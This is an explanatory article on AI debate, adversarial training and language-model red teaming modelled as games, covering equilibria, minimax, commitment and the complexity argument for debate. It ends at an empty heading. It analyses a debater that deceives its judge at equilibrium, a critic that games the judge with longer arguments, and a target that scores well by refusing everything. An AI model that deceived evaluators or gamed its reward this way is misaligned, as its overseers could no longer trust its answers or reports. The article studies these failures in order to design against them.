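# Debate and adversarial training as games: do their equilibria match the intended objective?

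## What does it mean to train a model through a game?

Most machine-learning models learn by lowering a fixed measure of error or raising a fixed score. Some methods instead train two models against each other in a game, where each model's score depends on what the other does. AI debate, adversarial training of classifiers and automated red teaming of language models all work this way. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, predicts where such a pair should settle if training succeeds. But the designer usually wants something other than good play, such as true answers, low error, or safe and useful replies. This is the intended objective, and a model can play its game perfectly without meeting it.

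### Three training games

In a debate, two models argue and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train models on questions whose answers a human cannot mark unaided. The judge can be a person or another model. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model solve mathematics problems and a critic argue that the solution was wrong, while a weaker language model voted on whether to accept it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback: a model's verdict supplies the reward that training pushes up.)

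Adversarial training is used on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. An otherwise accurate classifier can fail when an image is changed in a way too small for a person to notice, so designers train it on inputs that an attacker has altered. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) describes this as a game in which one player first picks a classifier and the other then picks the noise that does it the most damage. The game is the same whether the attacker is a second neural network or, as is usual, a search procedure.

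Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For a language model, the attacker writes prompts meant to draw a harmful reply and the target answers them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles and a separate model scores each exchange. Usually, attackers probe a frozen model and defenders patch it afterwards. Liu, Jiang and colleagues built their system because this routine leaves attackers specialising in obsolete exploits and defenders always responding late to new ones.

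Debate uses an opponent because nobody can score the intended objective directly. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to spot, but a rival rewarded for exposing flaws may spot it. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics so that they could measure accuracy from outside the debate, but they kept the correct answers out of debate training, reasoning that anyone who had such answers would train on them and skip the judge. In adversarial training, a designer can easily check whether a classifier gets one altered image right, but she cannot check every possible alteration, so she trains the classifier against an attacker that searches for the worst ones. Red teaming has both problems, because it requires searching the space of prompts and deciding whether each reply is harmful.

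### A debater that may deceive

A small example is enough to introduce the theory. Debater A chooses between an honest argument and a deceptive one. Debater B chooses whether to spend its turn checking A's evidence, without knowing which kind of argument it faces. These invented numbers are A's chances of winning the judge's verdict:

| | B checks | B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 0.8 | 0.6 |
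| A is deceptive | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Checking an honest argument helps A, because the judge then sees that the evidence holds up. Deception pays best when nobody looks.

A player's payoff is the number that training pushes it to maximise. Here A's payoff is its chance of winning and B's is one minus that, so the two add up to 1 in every cell. A game whose payoffs always add up to the same number is constant-sum, and if that number is zero the game is also called zero-sum. Subtracting a half from every payoff makes this game zero-sum without changing either player's best choice, which is why Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, calls the two kinds "effectively equivalent". Kenton and colleagues make the same remark about their own debates, where the solver receives the share r of the judge's votes and the critic receives 1 − r. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up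 to a fixed number, so both players can gain or lose together. *MAGIC* (2026), another red-teaming system, starts from a general-sum formulation, with one reward function for the attacker and another for the defender.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. A's best response is honesty if B checks the evidence (0.8 versus 0.3) and deception if B does not (0.9 versus 0.6). So A has no dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does. B has none either, because its best response is to check if A is deceptive and not to check if A is honest.

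A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. None of the four cells in the table qualifies, because in each, one player would do better by switching. An equilibrium exists only if the players can use mixed strategies, which choose at random among the fixed ("pure") ones.

Let p be the probability that A is honest. If B checks, A wins with probability 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.5p. If B does not check, A wins with probability 0.6p + 0.9(1 − p), or 0.9 − 0.3p. B will go for whichever is lower, so A does best where the two are equal:

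0.3 + 0.5p = 0.9 − 0.3p, so p = 0.75.

The same reasoning gives B's strategy. If B checks with probability q, an honest A wins with probability 0.6 + 0.2q and a deceptive A wins with probability 0.9 − 0.6q. The two probabilities are equal when q = 0.375. In equilibrium, A is honest 75% of the time, B checks 37.5% of the time, and A wins 67.5% of the debates.

A deceives in a quarter of its debates even in this exact solution, with no approximation or training failure. Its deceptive arguments win exactly as often as its honest ones (otherwise A would drop the weaker kind), so about one debate in six ends with the judge accepting a deceptive argument. Researchers who study law enforcement have long known this pattern. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the standard game between an inspector and someone tempted to break the rules has only one Nash equilibrium, in which inspection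 and violation both happen some of the time.

A is honest 75% of the time because of B's incentives. Checking a deceptive argument lowers A's chances of winning by 0.6, and checking an honest one raises them by 0.2, so B is indifferent between checking and not checking only if honest arguments are three times as common as deceptive ones. Suppose the designer finds a judge who is harder to fool, so that unchecked deception wins 0.7 of the time instead of 0.9. Checking a deceptive argument now gains B only 0.4, the ratio falls to two to one, and A deceives in a third of its debates instead of a quarter. The better judge leads to more deception because B has less reason to check. More effective checks reduce deception. If a checked deception wins 0.1 of the time instead of the original 0.3, A is honest 80% of the time.

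The problem goes away only when unchecked deception wins less than 0.6 of the time. Honesty then beats deception whether or not B checks, so it is A's dominant strategy. Some designers of debate rules aim to make honesty dominant. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a particular class of problems, honest and correct play is a dominant strategy for both debaters under its rules.

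### The minimax theorem, and who moves first

A player's minimax value is the payoff it can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. By being honest 75% of the time, A guarantees itself 0.675. By checking 37.5% of the time, B guarantees that A gets no more than 0.675. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way. If V(p, q) is A's chance of winning, his minimax theorem states that

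max over p of [min over q of V(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of V(p, q)].

On the left, A commits to a mixture and B responds; on the right, the roles are reversed. The theorem holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, if both players may mix. As Conitzer explains, it follows that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of such a game exactly when each player's strategy secures its guarantee. He adds that a computer can find these strategies efficiently for any game small enough to write out as a table, whereas nobody knows an efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. This is a large part of why zero-sum games appeal to designers.

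Without mixed strategies, the order of play starts to matter. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first and the follower responds optimally. Suppose A leads and can commit only to a pure strategy. If A commits to deception, B checks and A gets 0.3. If A commits to honesty, B does not check and A gets 0.6, so A chooses honesty. If B leads instead and commits to not checking, A deceives and gets 0.9. If B commits to checking, A is honest and gets 0.8. B prefers the second outcome, so it commits to checking.

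| Rules of play | A is honest | B checks | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, mixing allowed | 75% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| A commits first, pure strategies only | always | never | 60% |
| B commits first, pure strategies only | always | always | 80% |

The payoffs are identical in all three rows, but deception appears in only one. A designer who predicts a model's behaviour from the payoffs alone, without settling which solution concept fits her training set-up, can therefore easily be wrong. The table also shows that moving second is an advantage when the players cannot use mixed strategies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) finds the same advantage for the second debater in a simple formal model of debate.

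If the leader may commit to a mixture, the order of play no longer affects the payoff, as the theorem requires. Conitzer warns that committing to a mixture differs from tossing a coin and committing to the result, because in the second case the follower sees how the coin landed. Even with a mixture, the follower may have more than one best response. If B commits to checking 37.5% of the time, honesty and deception both win A 67.5% of its debates, so a wholly honest A and a wholly deceptive A are equally good responses. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes how the follower's behaviour switches at such a point, from always playing one action below the leader's equilibrium probability to always playing the other at or above it. If B commits to checking 38% of the time, honesty wins A 67.6% of its debates and deception 67.2%. A is then always honest, and B's win rate falls by only a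 tenth of a percentage point. But B has to stay committed, because if training keeps pushing it to win more, it will notice that A is honest and stop checking.

In general-sum games, the ability to commit to a strategy first can change the players' equilibrium payoffs, whether or not they can mix strategies. In Conitzer's example, a row player chooses Up or Down and a column player chooses Left or Right. The row player gets 1 from Up against Left and 3 from Up against Right, while Down gives 0 and 2. The column player gets 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. Up is dominant for the row player, so with simultaneous moves the players end at Up and Left and get 1 each. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player answers Right and the row player gets 2. If the row player instead commits to playing Down 51% of the time, the column player still answers Right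 and the row player averages 2.49. The Nash and Stackelberg solutions therefore differ, and the minimax theorem does not apply because the game is not zero-sum.

Trained models are often closer to the pure rows of the table than to the mixed one. An ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so it is a pure strategy. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one class of points at 0, another class split between −1 and 1, and an attacker who can shift any point by up to 1. Each of its two classifiers errs on a quarter of the points when nobody attacks and on all of them under attack. Tossing a coin between the two reduces the error under attack to three quarters. If the attacker always shifts the points at 0 the same way, a classifier that knows the direction can cut the error to one half.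 The error settles at three quarters, with neither side able to improve, only when the attacker randomises too. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) accordingly separates the problem into three games, in which the classifier leads, the attacker leads, or both move simultaneously, and identifies standard adversarial training with the game the classifier leads.

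Versions of the minimax theorem also cover games with infinitely many strategies, such as all possible settings of a network's weights, but they need more conditions. A standard version requires the strategy sets to be convex (any blend of two allowed strategies is also allowed) and compact (roughly, bounded and including their edges). The payoff must also be continuous, convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's choice, so that a blend of two strategies is never worse for a player than the average of their two results. Neural networks do not generally satisfy these conditions, and without them, Jin and colleagues point out, the two orders of play generally give different values and a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies may not exist. In their example, one player picks x to lower the payoff sin(x + y) and the other picks y to raise it. Whatever values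 they pick, one of them can gain by changing theirs. A solution in which one player leads still exists if the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact.

### Where the outcome and the objective can part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the debater to answer almost all questions correctly. The running example has only one equilibrium, and it fails this standard. In general, a trained model can miss the intended objective because of the payoff, the equilibrium concept, the strategies the players can carry out, or the learning process.

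The payoff is the most familiar of these. The table above records only who won, not whether A's answer was true. Kovařík and Carey define the debaters' payoffs separately from "debate error", which measures how far the winning answer is from the truth. Kenton and colleagues saw such a gap in early training runs without a word limit. The critic's arguments grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer fixed this but limited what a critic could explain. In red teaming, a target that scores only for harmless replies can similarly do well by refusing everything, so Liu and colleagues also have the attacker send harmless prompts and penalise the target for refusing them.

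Even with the right payoff, the designer may rely on the wrong equilibrium concept. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied a game in which one network tries to persuade another of an answer. The desired behavior, reliable proof-checking, was an equilibrium in three of the game's eight versions, which differed only in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem. *MAGIC* relies on subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the target to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists which concept suits AI systems as an open problem and suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow for systems that can credibly commit to actions.

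The theorems also assume that players can find and carry out their best strategies. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) shows that the minimax theorem fails when a player can mix only a limited number of pure strategies. In the running example, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.675 when limited to one. Limited computing power probably matters more, because a deceptive argument can succeed if B cannot find its flaw, even if a perfect B would. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, therefore requires that honesty be the best strategy for both debaters at equilibrium, and that this still hold for debaters with realistic computational limits.

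Training may never settle at an equilibrium. If A and B in the example each keep switching to the best response to the other's latest strategy, they cycle. A is honest, so B stops checking, so A starts to deceive, so B checks again, and A returns to honesty. Jin and colleagues note that gradient descent ascent, the common method that follows the payoff's gradient down for one player's parameters and up for the other's, can also end in a cycle. Irving and colleagues anticipated a similar problem for debate in 2018. Models might learn to be honest, lose the skill of answering dishonest arguments because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to the next dishonest argument.

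## When can a problem be turned into a zero-sum game without changing its solution?

A debater can win only if its opponent loses, so debate payoffs are naturally opposed. Many problems, however, are not zero-sum. Checking evidence may lower one debater's payoff without raising the other's, and an attacker may care about things that do not affect the defender. A designer can sometimes still get the advantages of a zero-sum game without changing the equilibria, because games with different payoffs can give the players the same incentives.

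### The best-response test

Suppose that in the running example B pays a fee of 0.1 whenever it checks A's evidence, and nobody receives the money. The payoffs now add up to 0.9 if B checks and to 1 if it does not, so the game is general-sum. Suppose next that the fee goes to A. The payoffs add up to 1 again, and A's incentives have not changed, because when B checks, A collects the 0.1 whether it was honest or deceptive. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, and the second is constant-sum. A's payoffs in it are:

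| | B checks | B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A is deceptive | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If A is honest with probability p, it gets 0.4 + 0.5p when B checks and 0.9 − 0.3p when B does not. The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.625. The same calculation for B gives a checking rate of 37.5%, as before. So the fee reduces how often A is honest from 75% to 62.5%. The designer can work this out with the minimax theorem even though nobody in the real game pays A anything.

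The general rule concerns a player who chooses x against an opponent who chooses y. Replace the player's payoff u(x, y) with

v(x, y) = a·u(x, y) + c(y),

where a is a positive number and c(y) depends only on the opponent's move. Now compare two strategies, x₁ and x₂, against the same y:

v(x₁, y) − v(x₂, y) = a·[u(x₁, y) − u(x₂, y)].

The term c(y) drops out because it is the same for both strategies. Multiplying by a positive number does not change the sign of the difference, so x₁ beats x₂ under the new payoff exactly when it did under the old one. If the opponent mixes, c(y) becomes an average that still does not depend on x, so it also drops out. The player's best responses are therefore unchanged, and so are the Nash equilibria.

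It follows that a general-sum game has the same Nash equilibria as some zero-sum game if there are positive numbers a and b for which

a·u₁(x, y) + b·u₂(x, y) = f(x) + g(y).

The designer subtracts g(y) from player 1's scaled payoff and f(x) from player 2's, so the resulting payoffs sum to zero. A constant-sum game is the trivial case because its payoffs already sum to a constant without rescaling.

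When each player has only two strategies, we can take each player's table, add the two payoffs on one diagonal, and subtract the other two, using the same diagonal for both players. If the two results have opposite signs, suitable values of a and b exist. With the fee, the results are 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, so such values exist.

For larger games, it helps to check which moves each part of a reward depends on. If a designer penalizes a red-teaming attacker for long prompts, the penalty depends only on the attacker's move, so the designer can make the game zero-sum again on paper, without changing its solution, by adding the same amount to the defender's reward. A penalty on the defender for refusing a harmless prompt depends on both the prompt and the reply, so this method generally fails unless the attacker's reward rises by as much as the defender's falls.

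Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considers every rule that replaces each payoff with some function of itself, where the function can differ for each player and each cell of the table. Among these rules, only the changes described above, which he calls positive affine transformations, preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. Keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes is not enough. If we drop the fee and give B one minus the square of A's chance of winning, instead of one minus the chance itself, B still ranks the four cells in the same order and still wants to check only deceptive arguments. But A's equilibrium honesty falls from 75% to 72%, because squaring changes how much B gains from checking in each case.

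A different change may still work for a particular game. Checking this by comparing equilibria directly is likely to be slow. Tewolde cites a proof that deciding whether two games have the same set of Nash equilibria is co-NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Strictly competitive and strategically zero-sum games

A game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players change their mixed strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Every such game is a rescaled zero-sum game, meaning that one player's payoff equals a constant minus a positive multiple of the other's. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) traces this claim to a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa, and its explicit statement to a 1987 survey by Robert Aumann. Neither work gave a proof. *A Note on Strictly Competitive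 Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) gave two.

Their combinatorial proof reverses the signs in the second player's table and rescales both tables to run from 0 to 1. The highest entries of the two tables must then fall in the same cells, and so must the lowest, since otherwise some change of cell would hurt one player without helping the other. If the tables still differed, there would be a cell where they differed most. The players could shift their mixtures gradually from a lowest cell to a highest one until the first table's average equaled its entry in that cell. Because the game is strictly competitive, the second table's average would then equal its own entry there too, so the average difference under this mixture would equal the largest difference. But the mixture puts some weight on the highest cell, where the difference is zero, so the average difference must be smaller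 than the largest. The two tables must therefore be identical.

The theorem depends on the phrase "mixed strategies" in the definition. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, define strict competition by the players' rankings of fixed outcomes, but Khan and colleagues warn that players who rank fixed outcomes in opposite orders may not rank mixed strategies that way. With the squared payoff, for example, A and B rank the four cells in opposite orders, but both prefer an honest, unchecked argument to a deceptive one that B checks 51% of the time. A's chance of winning is 60% in the first case and 59.4% in the second, and B's payoff is 0.64 and about 0.56. The game is therefore not strictly competitive under the theorem's definition.

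Khan and colleagues extend the theorem to any game in which players can blend their strategies and each payoff is linear in each player's blend. There can be infinitely many underlying strategies, so the result also covers players who randomise over all possible settings of a network's weights.

The best-response test covers more games than this. For example, it can convert the game with the squared payoff if A's payoff is first multiplied by 1.25. Moulin and Vial (1978) named the wider class in *Strategically zero-sum games*. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) restate the definition in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. A two-player game is strategically zero-sum if there is a zero-sum game with the same strategies in which each player ranks its own strategies the same way against every fixed strategy of the opponent.

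| Type of game | What the players' payoffs must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Constant-sum | They add up to the same number in every cell |
| Strictly competitive | One is a constant minus a positive multiple of the other |
| Row-constant | Their sum depends on only one player's move |
| Strategically zero-sum | Each player compares its own strategies as in some zero-sum game |

The debate with a fee is row-constant because the sum of the players' payoffs depends only on whether B checks. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) places both row-constant and strictly competitive games in Moulin and Vial's class.

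The class even contains some games whose payoffs cannot be made to cancel by scaling and shifting, such as Conitzer's commitment game. Up is dominant for the row player in that game, and as long as it stays dominant, the sizes of the row player's payoffs can change without affecting its choices. Leonardos and Melolidakis report Moulin and Vial's general result, which covers this case, that every two-by-two game that is "trivial" for one player, for example because that player has a strictly dominated strategy, is strategically zero-sum.

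When a game is small enough to write out as a payoff table, it is practical to test whether it has an equivalent zero-sum game. According to *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019), a test based on Moulin and Vial's characterisation takes time proportional to m³n³ when the players have m and n strategies, and it also finds an equivalent zero-sum game if one exists. No one can write out such a table for two language models, so a designer has to argue from the form of the rewards instead.

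### What the conversion loses

The conversion preserves best responses, but the new payoffs may no longer show that the players would do better by cooperating. Suppose each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 3. Paying is never a best response, so neither pays and both get 0, although both would get 2 if both paid. Each player's gain of 3 depends only on the other's move, so under the test the designer can replace it with any other number. If she replaces it with 1, each player receives exactly what the other pays, and the game is zero-sum. If she replaces it with −1, both players lose 1 for every payment either makes, so their payoffs are identical and they have no conflict.

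*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) studies games that are equivalent in this way to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. The total payoff in either version does not reflect that mutual payment was better for everyone. A designer who cares about total welfare therefore has to measure it with the original payoffs.

Stackelberg solutions can change as well. The proof of the test relies on the player being unable to affect the opponent's move, but affecting it is the whole point of committing first. Leonardos and Melolidakis give this example, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

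| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 10, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

Top is dominant for the row player and Left is the best response to it, so in the only Nash equilibrium each player gets 3. If the row player instead commits to playing Top a third of the time, the column player is willing to answer Right, and the row player averages 9⅓. Subtracting 8 from the row player's payoff whenever the column player chooses Right leaves the best responses and the Nash equilibrium unchanged, but the row player no longer benefits from getting its opponent to choose Right. Its best commitment is then Top, which earns it 3.

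A strictly competitive game can be converted to a zero-sum game without changing a leader's preferences, because the conversion only multiplies payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant, neither of which depends on anyone's move. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that in these games, and in a somewhat larger class, the payoff a player can guarantee, its payoff at every Nash equilibrium and its payoff from committing first are all equal. In most general-sum games, each of these payoffs is at least as high as the one before it, and the gaps can be large.

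### Outside the class

Suppose two players each choose 1 or 2. Both get 2 if both choose 1, both get 1 if both choose 2, and otherwise they get nothing. Neither has a dominant strategy, and the diagonal payoffs minus the off-diagonal payoffs come to 3 for each player, so the signs are the same rather than opposed. The game has three Nash equilibria, in which both choose 1, both choose 2, or each independently chooses 1 a third of the time. These give each player an average of 2, 1 and ⅔ respectively. A designer can't predict a single value from the payoffs, because the outcome depends on which equilibrium training reaches.

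The equilibria are not interchangeable either. In a zero-sum game, if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. Here, a player that learned to choose 1 and a player that learned to choose 2 get nothing when they play each other. So a designer who trains two models in separate runs and then deploys them against each other can't be sure they will play an equilibrium, even if each run found one.

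Coordination could also improve on the third equilibrium. If the players watched the same coin and both chose 1 on heads and 2 on tails, each would average 1.5 instead of ⅔. Moulin and Vial show that, for a broad family of ways to correlate the players' choices, strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which correlation cannot improve on any equilibrium that uses every strategy. Equivalence to a zero-sum game therefore limits what the two sides can gain by colluding, at least at equilibria of this kind.

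A cautious defender can try to make her own worst result as good as possible or the attacker's best result as bad as possible. These aims are equivalent in a zero-sum game, but in other games they can require different strategies. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a defender who can guard one of three targets. All three appeal equally to the attacker, but catching him is worth more to her at some than at others. She minimizes his best payoff by guarding each target a third of the time, but maximizes her own worst payoff by guarding them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

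Some general-sum games keep more of these advantages than others. Korzhyk and colleagues study games in which guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts an attacker who chooses one target. The two effects need not be equal. They prove that the Nash equilibria of these games are interchangeable. If a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group, the defender's Stackelberg strategies are also Nash strategies, so she doesn't need to know whether the attacker has watched her patrols. This result and several of the others fail if the attacker can strike more than one target at once.

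With three players, the zero-sum condition by itself guarantees almost nothing. Any two-player game, including the coordination game above, becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The first two players still face the same incentives. So solving three-player zero-sum games in general is at least as hard as solving two-player general-sum games.

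Some zero-sum games with more than two players keep part of what holds for two. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, considers many-player games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player contests and the total over all players is zero. Linear programming can find equilibria of these games efficiently. However, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, and the equilibrium strategies need not be interchangeable or give each player its best guarantee. In debate, if the designer trains the judge as well, the judge becomes a third player and the minimax theorem no longer covers the whole game, even if the debaters' payoffs still add up to 1.

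### Disguise or garble

Designers often make a game zero-sum by simply replacing the attacker's real payoff with the negative of the defender's. This can change the solution even when another conversion would preserve it.

Suppose a defender has time to train its model against only one kind of attack. A disguised request hides a harmful question inside an innocent one, and garbled input makes the model produce nonsense. The attacker wants answers to harmful questions, so nonsense is useless to it and garbling wastes its effort. With the defender's payoff first, the game is:

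| | Attacker disguises | Attacker garbles |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trains against disguise (d) | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Defender trains against garble (h) | −2, 2 | −2.5, −1 |

Disguise is the attacker's dominant strategy because its payoff is 0 or 2, while the payoff from garbling is always −1. The defender's best response to disguise is d, so the only equilibrium is (d, disguise), where the defender loses nothing.

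If the attacker's payoffs are instead the negative of the defender's, garbling earns the attacker 3 against d and 2.5 against h, while disguise earns 0 and 2. Garbling is now dominant, and the defender's best response to it is h, so the equilibrium moves to (h, garble). If the designer deploys a defender trained this way, the real attacker will disguise its requests, and the defender will lose 2 when it could have lost nothing by playing d.

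*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to negated rewards in red teaming.

The real game does have an equivalent zero-sum game. Multiply the attacker's payoffs by 1.25, take 0.5 off them whenever the defender plays h, and add 4.25 to the defender's payoff whenever the attacker garbles. The defender's payoffs become:

| | Attacker disguises | Attacker garbles |
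|---|---|---|
| Defender trains against disguise (d) | 0 | 1.25 |
| Defender trains against garble (h) | −2 | 1.75 |

The attacker's payoffs are now the negatives of the defender's, and the equilibrium is still (d, disguise). In this version the defender gains when the attacker garbles, so the attacker has the same reason to avoid garbling as the real attacker. Negating the defender's original payoffs would not give the attacker that reason.

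The same mistake is possible whenever an attack has a cost to the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues cite this cost as one reason why attackers' aims are not exactly opposed to defenders'. The cost alone does not prevent the game from being converted into a zero-sum one, because it depends only on the attacker's move, but the designer has to know the cost to make the conversion.

The crude version is still useful when the designer knows nothing about the attacker. A defender that plays d can lose as much as 3, while one that plays h can lose at most 2.5. Mixing the two does not improve on h, because the defender's expected loss from garbling is then between 2.5 and 3. So h gives the best guarantee. In general, giving the attacker the negative of the defender's payoffs and solving the resulting zero-sum game yields the defender's best worst-case strategy, whatever the real attacker wants. The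 zero-sum game is therefore the right one if the worst case is the intended objective. Adversarial training of classifiers starts from such an objective, the error under the most damaging alteration, although in practice it minimises a smooth substitute for that error.

Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on who the attackers are. If a share g of them are saboteurs who garble and the rest disguise, the defender loses 3g on average with d and 2 + 0.5g with h, so d is better unless more than 80% of attackers are saboteurs. A designer who is fairly sure that attackers want usable answers should choose d, because protecting against the worst case with h would mean a much higher average loss. A designer who has no idea what attackers want, or who could not survive a loss of 3, has a good reason to choose h.

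A designer can find the worst case knowing only her own payoffs, which is much of its appeal. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a defender computing a Stackelberg strategy also needs the attacker's payoffs, which she rarely knows exactly. The systems they describe for scheduling police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on American flights nevertheless use general-sum payoffs, with the defender as leader.

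## Does the debate game reward the true answer?

The minimax theorem applies to debate without any conversion. It remains to ask whether the strategies that solve the game also produce true answers.

### From question to verdict

The protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
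4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Training pushes each debater to maximise its probability of winning. The two probabilities add up to 1.

After training, the designer can stop at step 2 and use the answer without a debate.

In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. A answers Alaska and B answers Bali. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If A switches to Hawaii halfway through, it loses, because it has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument instead of listing all the pros and cons. Irving and colleagues hope that one line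 is enough if the players are strong, just as a single game of Go between two professionals is evidence of who plays better. The proposal depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose A defends a claim with one of two arguments, B chooses one of two replies, and the judge then rules:

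| | B gives reply 1 | B gives reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A gives argument 1 | A wins | B wins |
| A gives argument 2 | A wins | A wins |

Backward induction solves a game like this by starting from the last move. After argument 1, B gives reply 2 and wins. After argument 2, B loses whatever it does. A foresees this and opens with argument 2. So A wins exactly when some argument wins against every reply, or ∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1, where H is the judge's verdict. The result depends on all four possible endings, or 1,024 in a game with ten moves and two options at each, but the judge rules on only one.

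Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the question's length. NP contains those where a "yes" has a proof a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

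A judge limited to polynomial time can answer questions in P by herself. If one model gives her an answer with a supporting argument, she can settle questions in NP, because she only has to check the argument. Every further turn by an opponent adds another "for all" or "there exists" to the formula that expresses the question. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate settles every question in PSPACE. Their proof is short because a standard theorem shows that every PSPACE question can be written in this alternating form.

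Counting primes shows how little the judge has to check. Suppose A claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). A must then say how many lie in 1–8 and how many in 9–16. The true counts are four and two, so A has to lie about at least one half, and it says four and three. B points to 9–16, and A has to divide its three between 9–12 and 13–16, which contain one each. It says one and two. B points to 13–16, A claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and B points to 15–16. A now has to name a prime there and picks 15. The judge checks only that number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for B. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the first trillion numbers takes about 40 splits. If A had told the truth at the start, B would have had no false half to point to.

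The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits she must read is proportional to the logarithm of the problem's length. If a circuit of size s can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a circuit with a million gates.

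Irving and colleagues call the complexity argument an analogy. The argument assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters always find the best move, which models with limited computing power may not do.

### The digit experiment

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network already trained to recognise a digit from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. A tree-search algorithm played both sides, simulating 10,000 continuations before each move, so the debaters needed no training.

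| | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change its claim | Honest player wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison with the judge's own accuracy, because there the judge still chooses among all ten digits, while in the last column it compares only two. Much of the improvement comes from making the liar commit to its claim, especially with four pixels.

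The committed liar still won 11.1% of the six-pixel games. Both players could consult the judge as they searched, so weak play probably explains few of these wins. Most of the successful lies were about 8s and 9s. For example, a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think these lies worked because players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not show a black gap where an 8 would have been white.

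Later researchers moved on to language models arguing about hidden passages, mathematics and code, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts.

### Noise and bias in the judge

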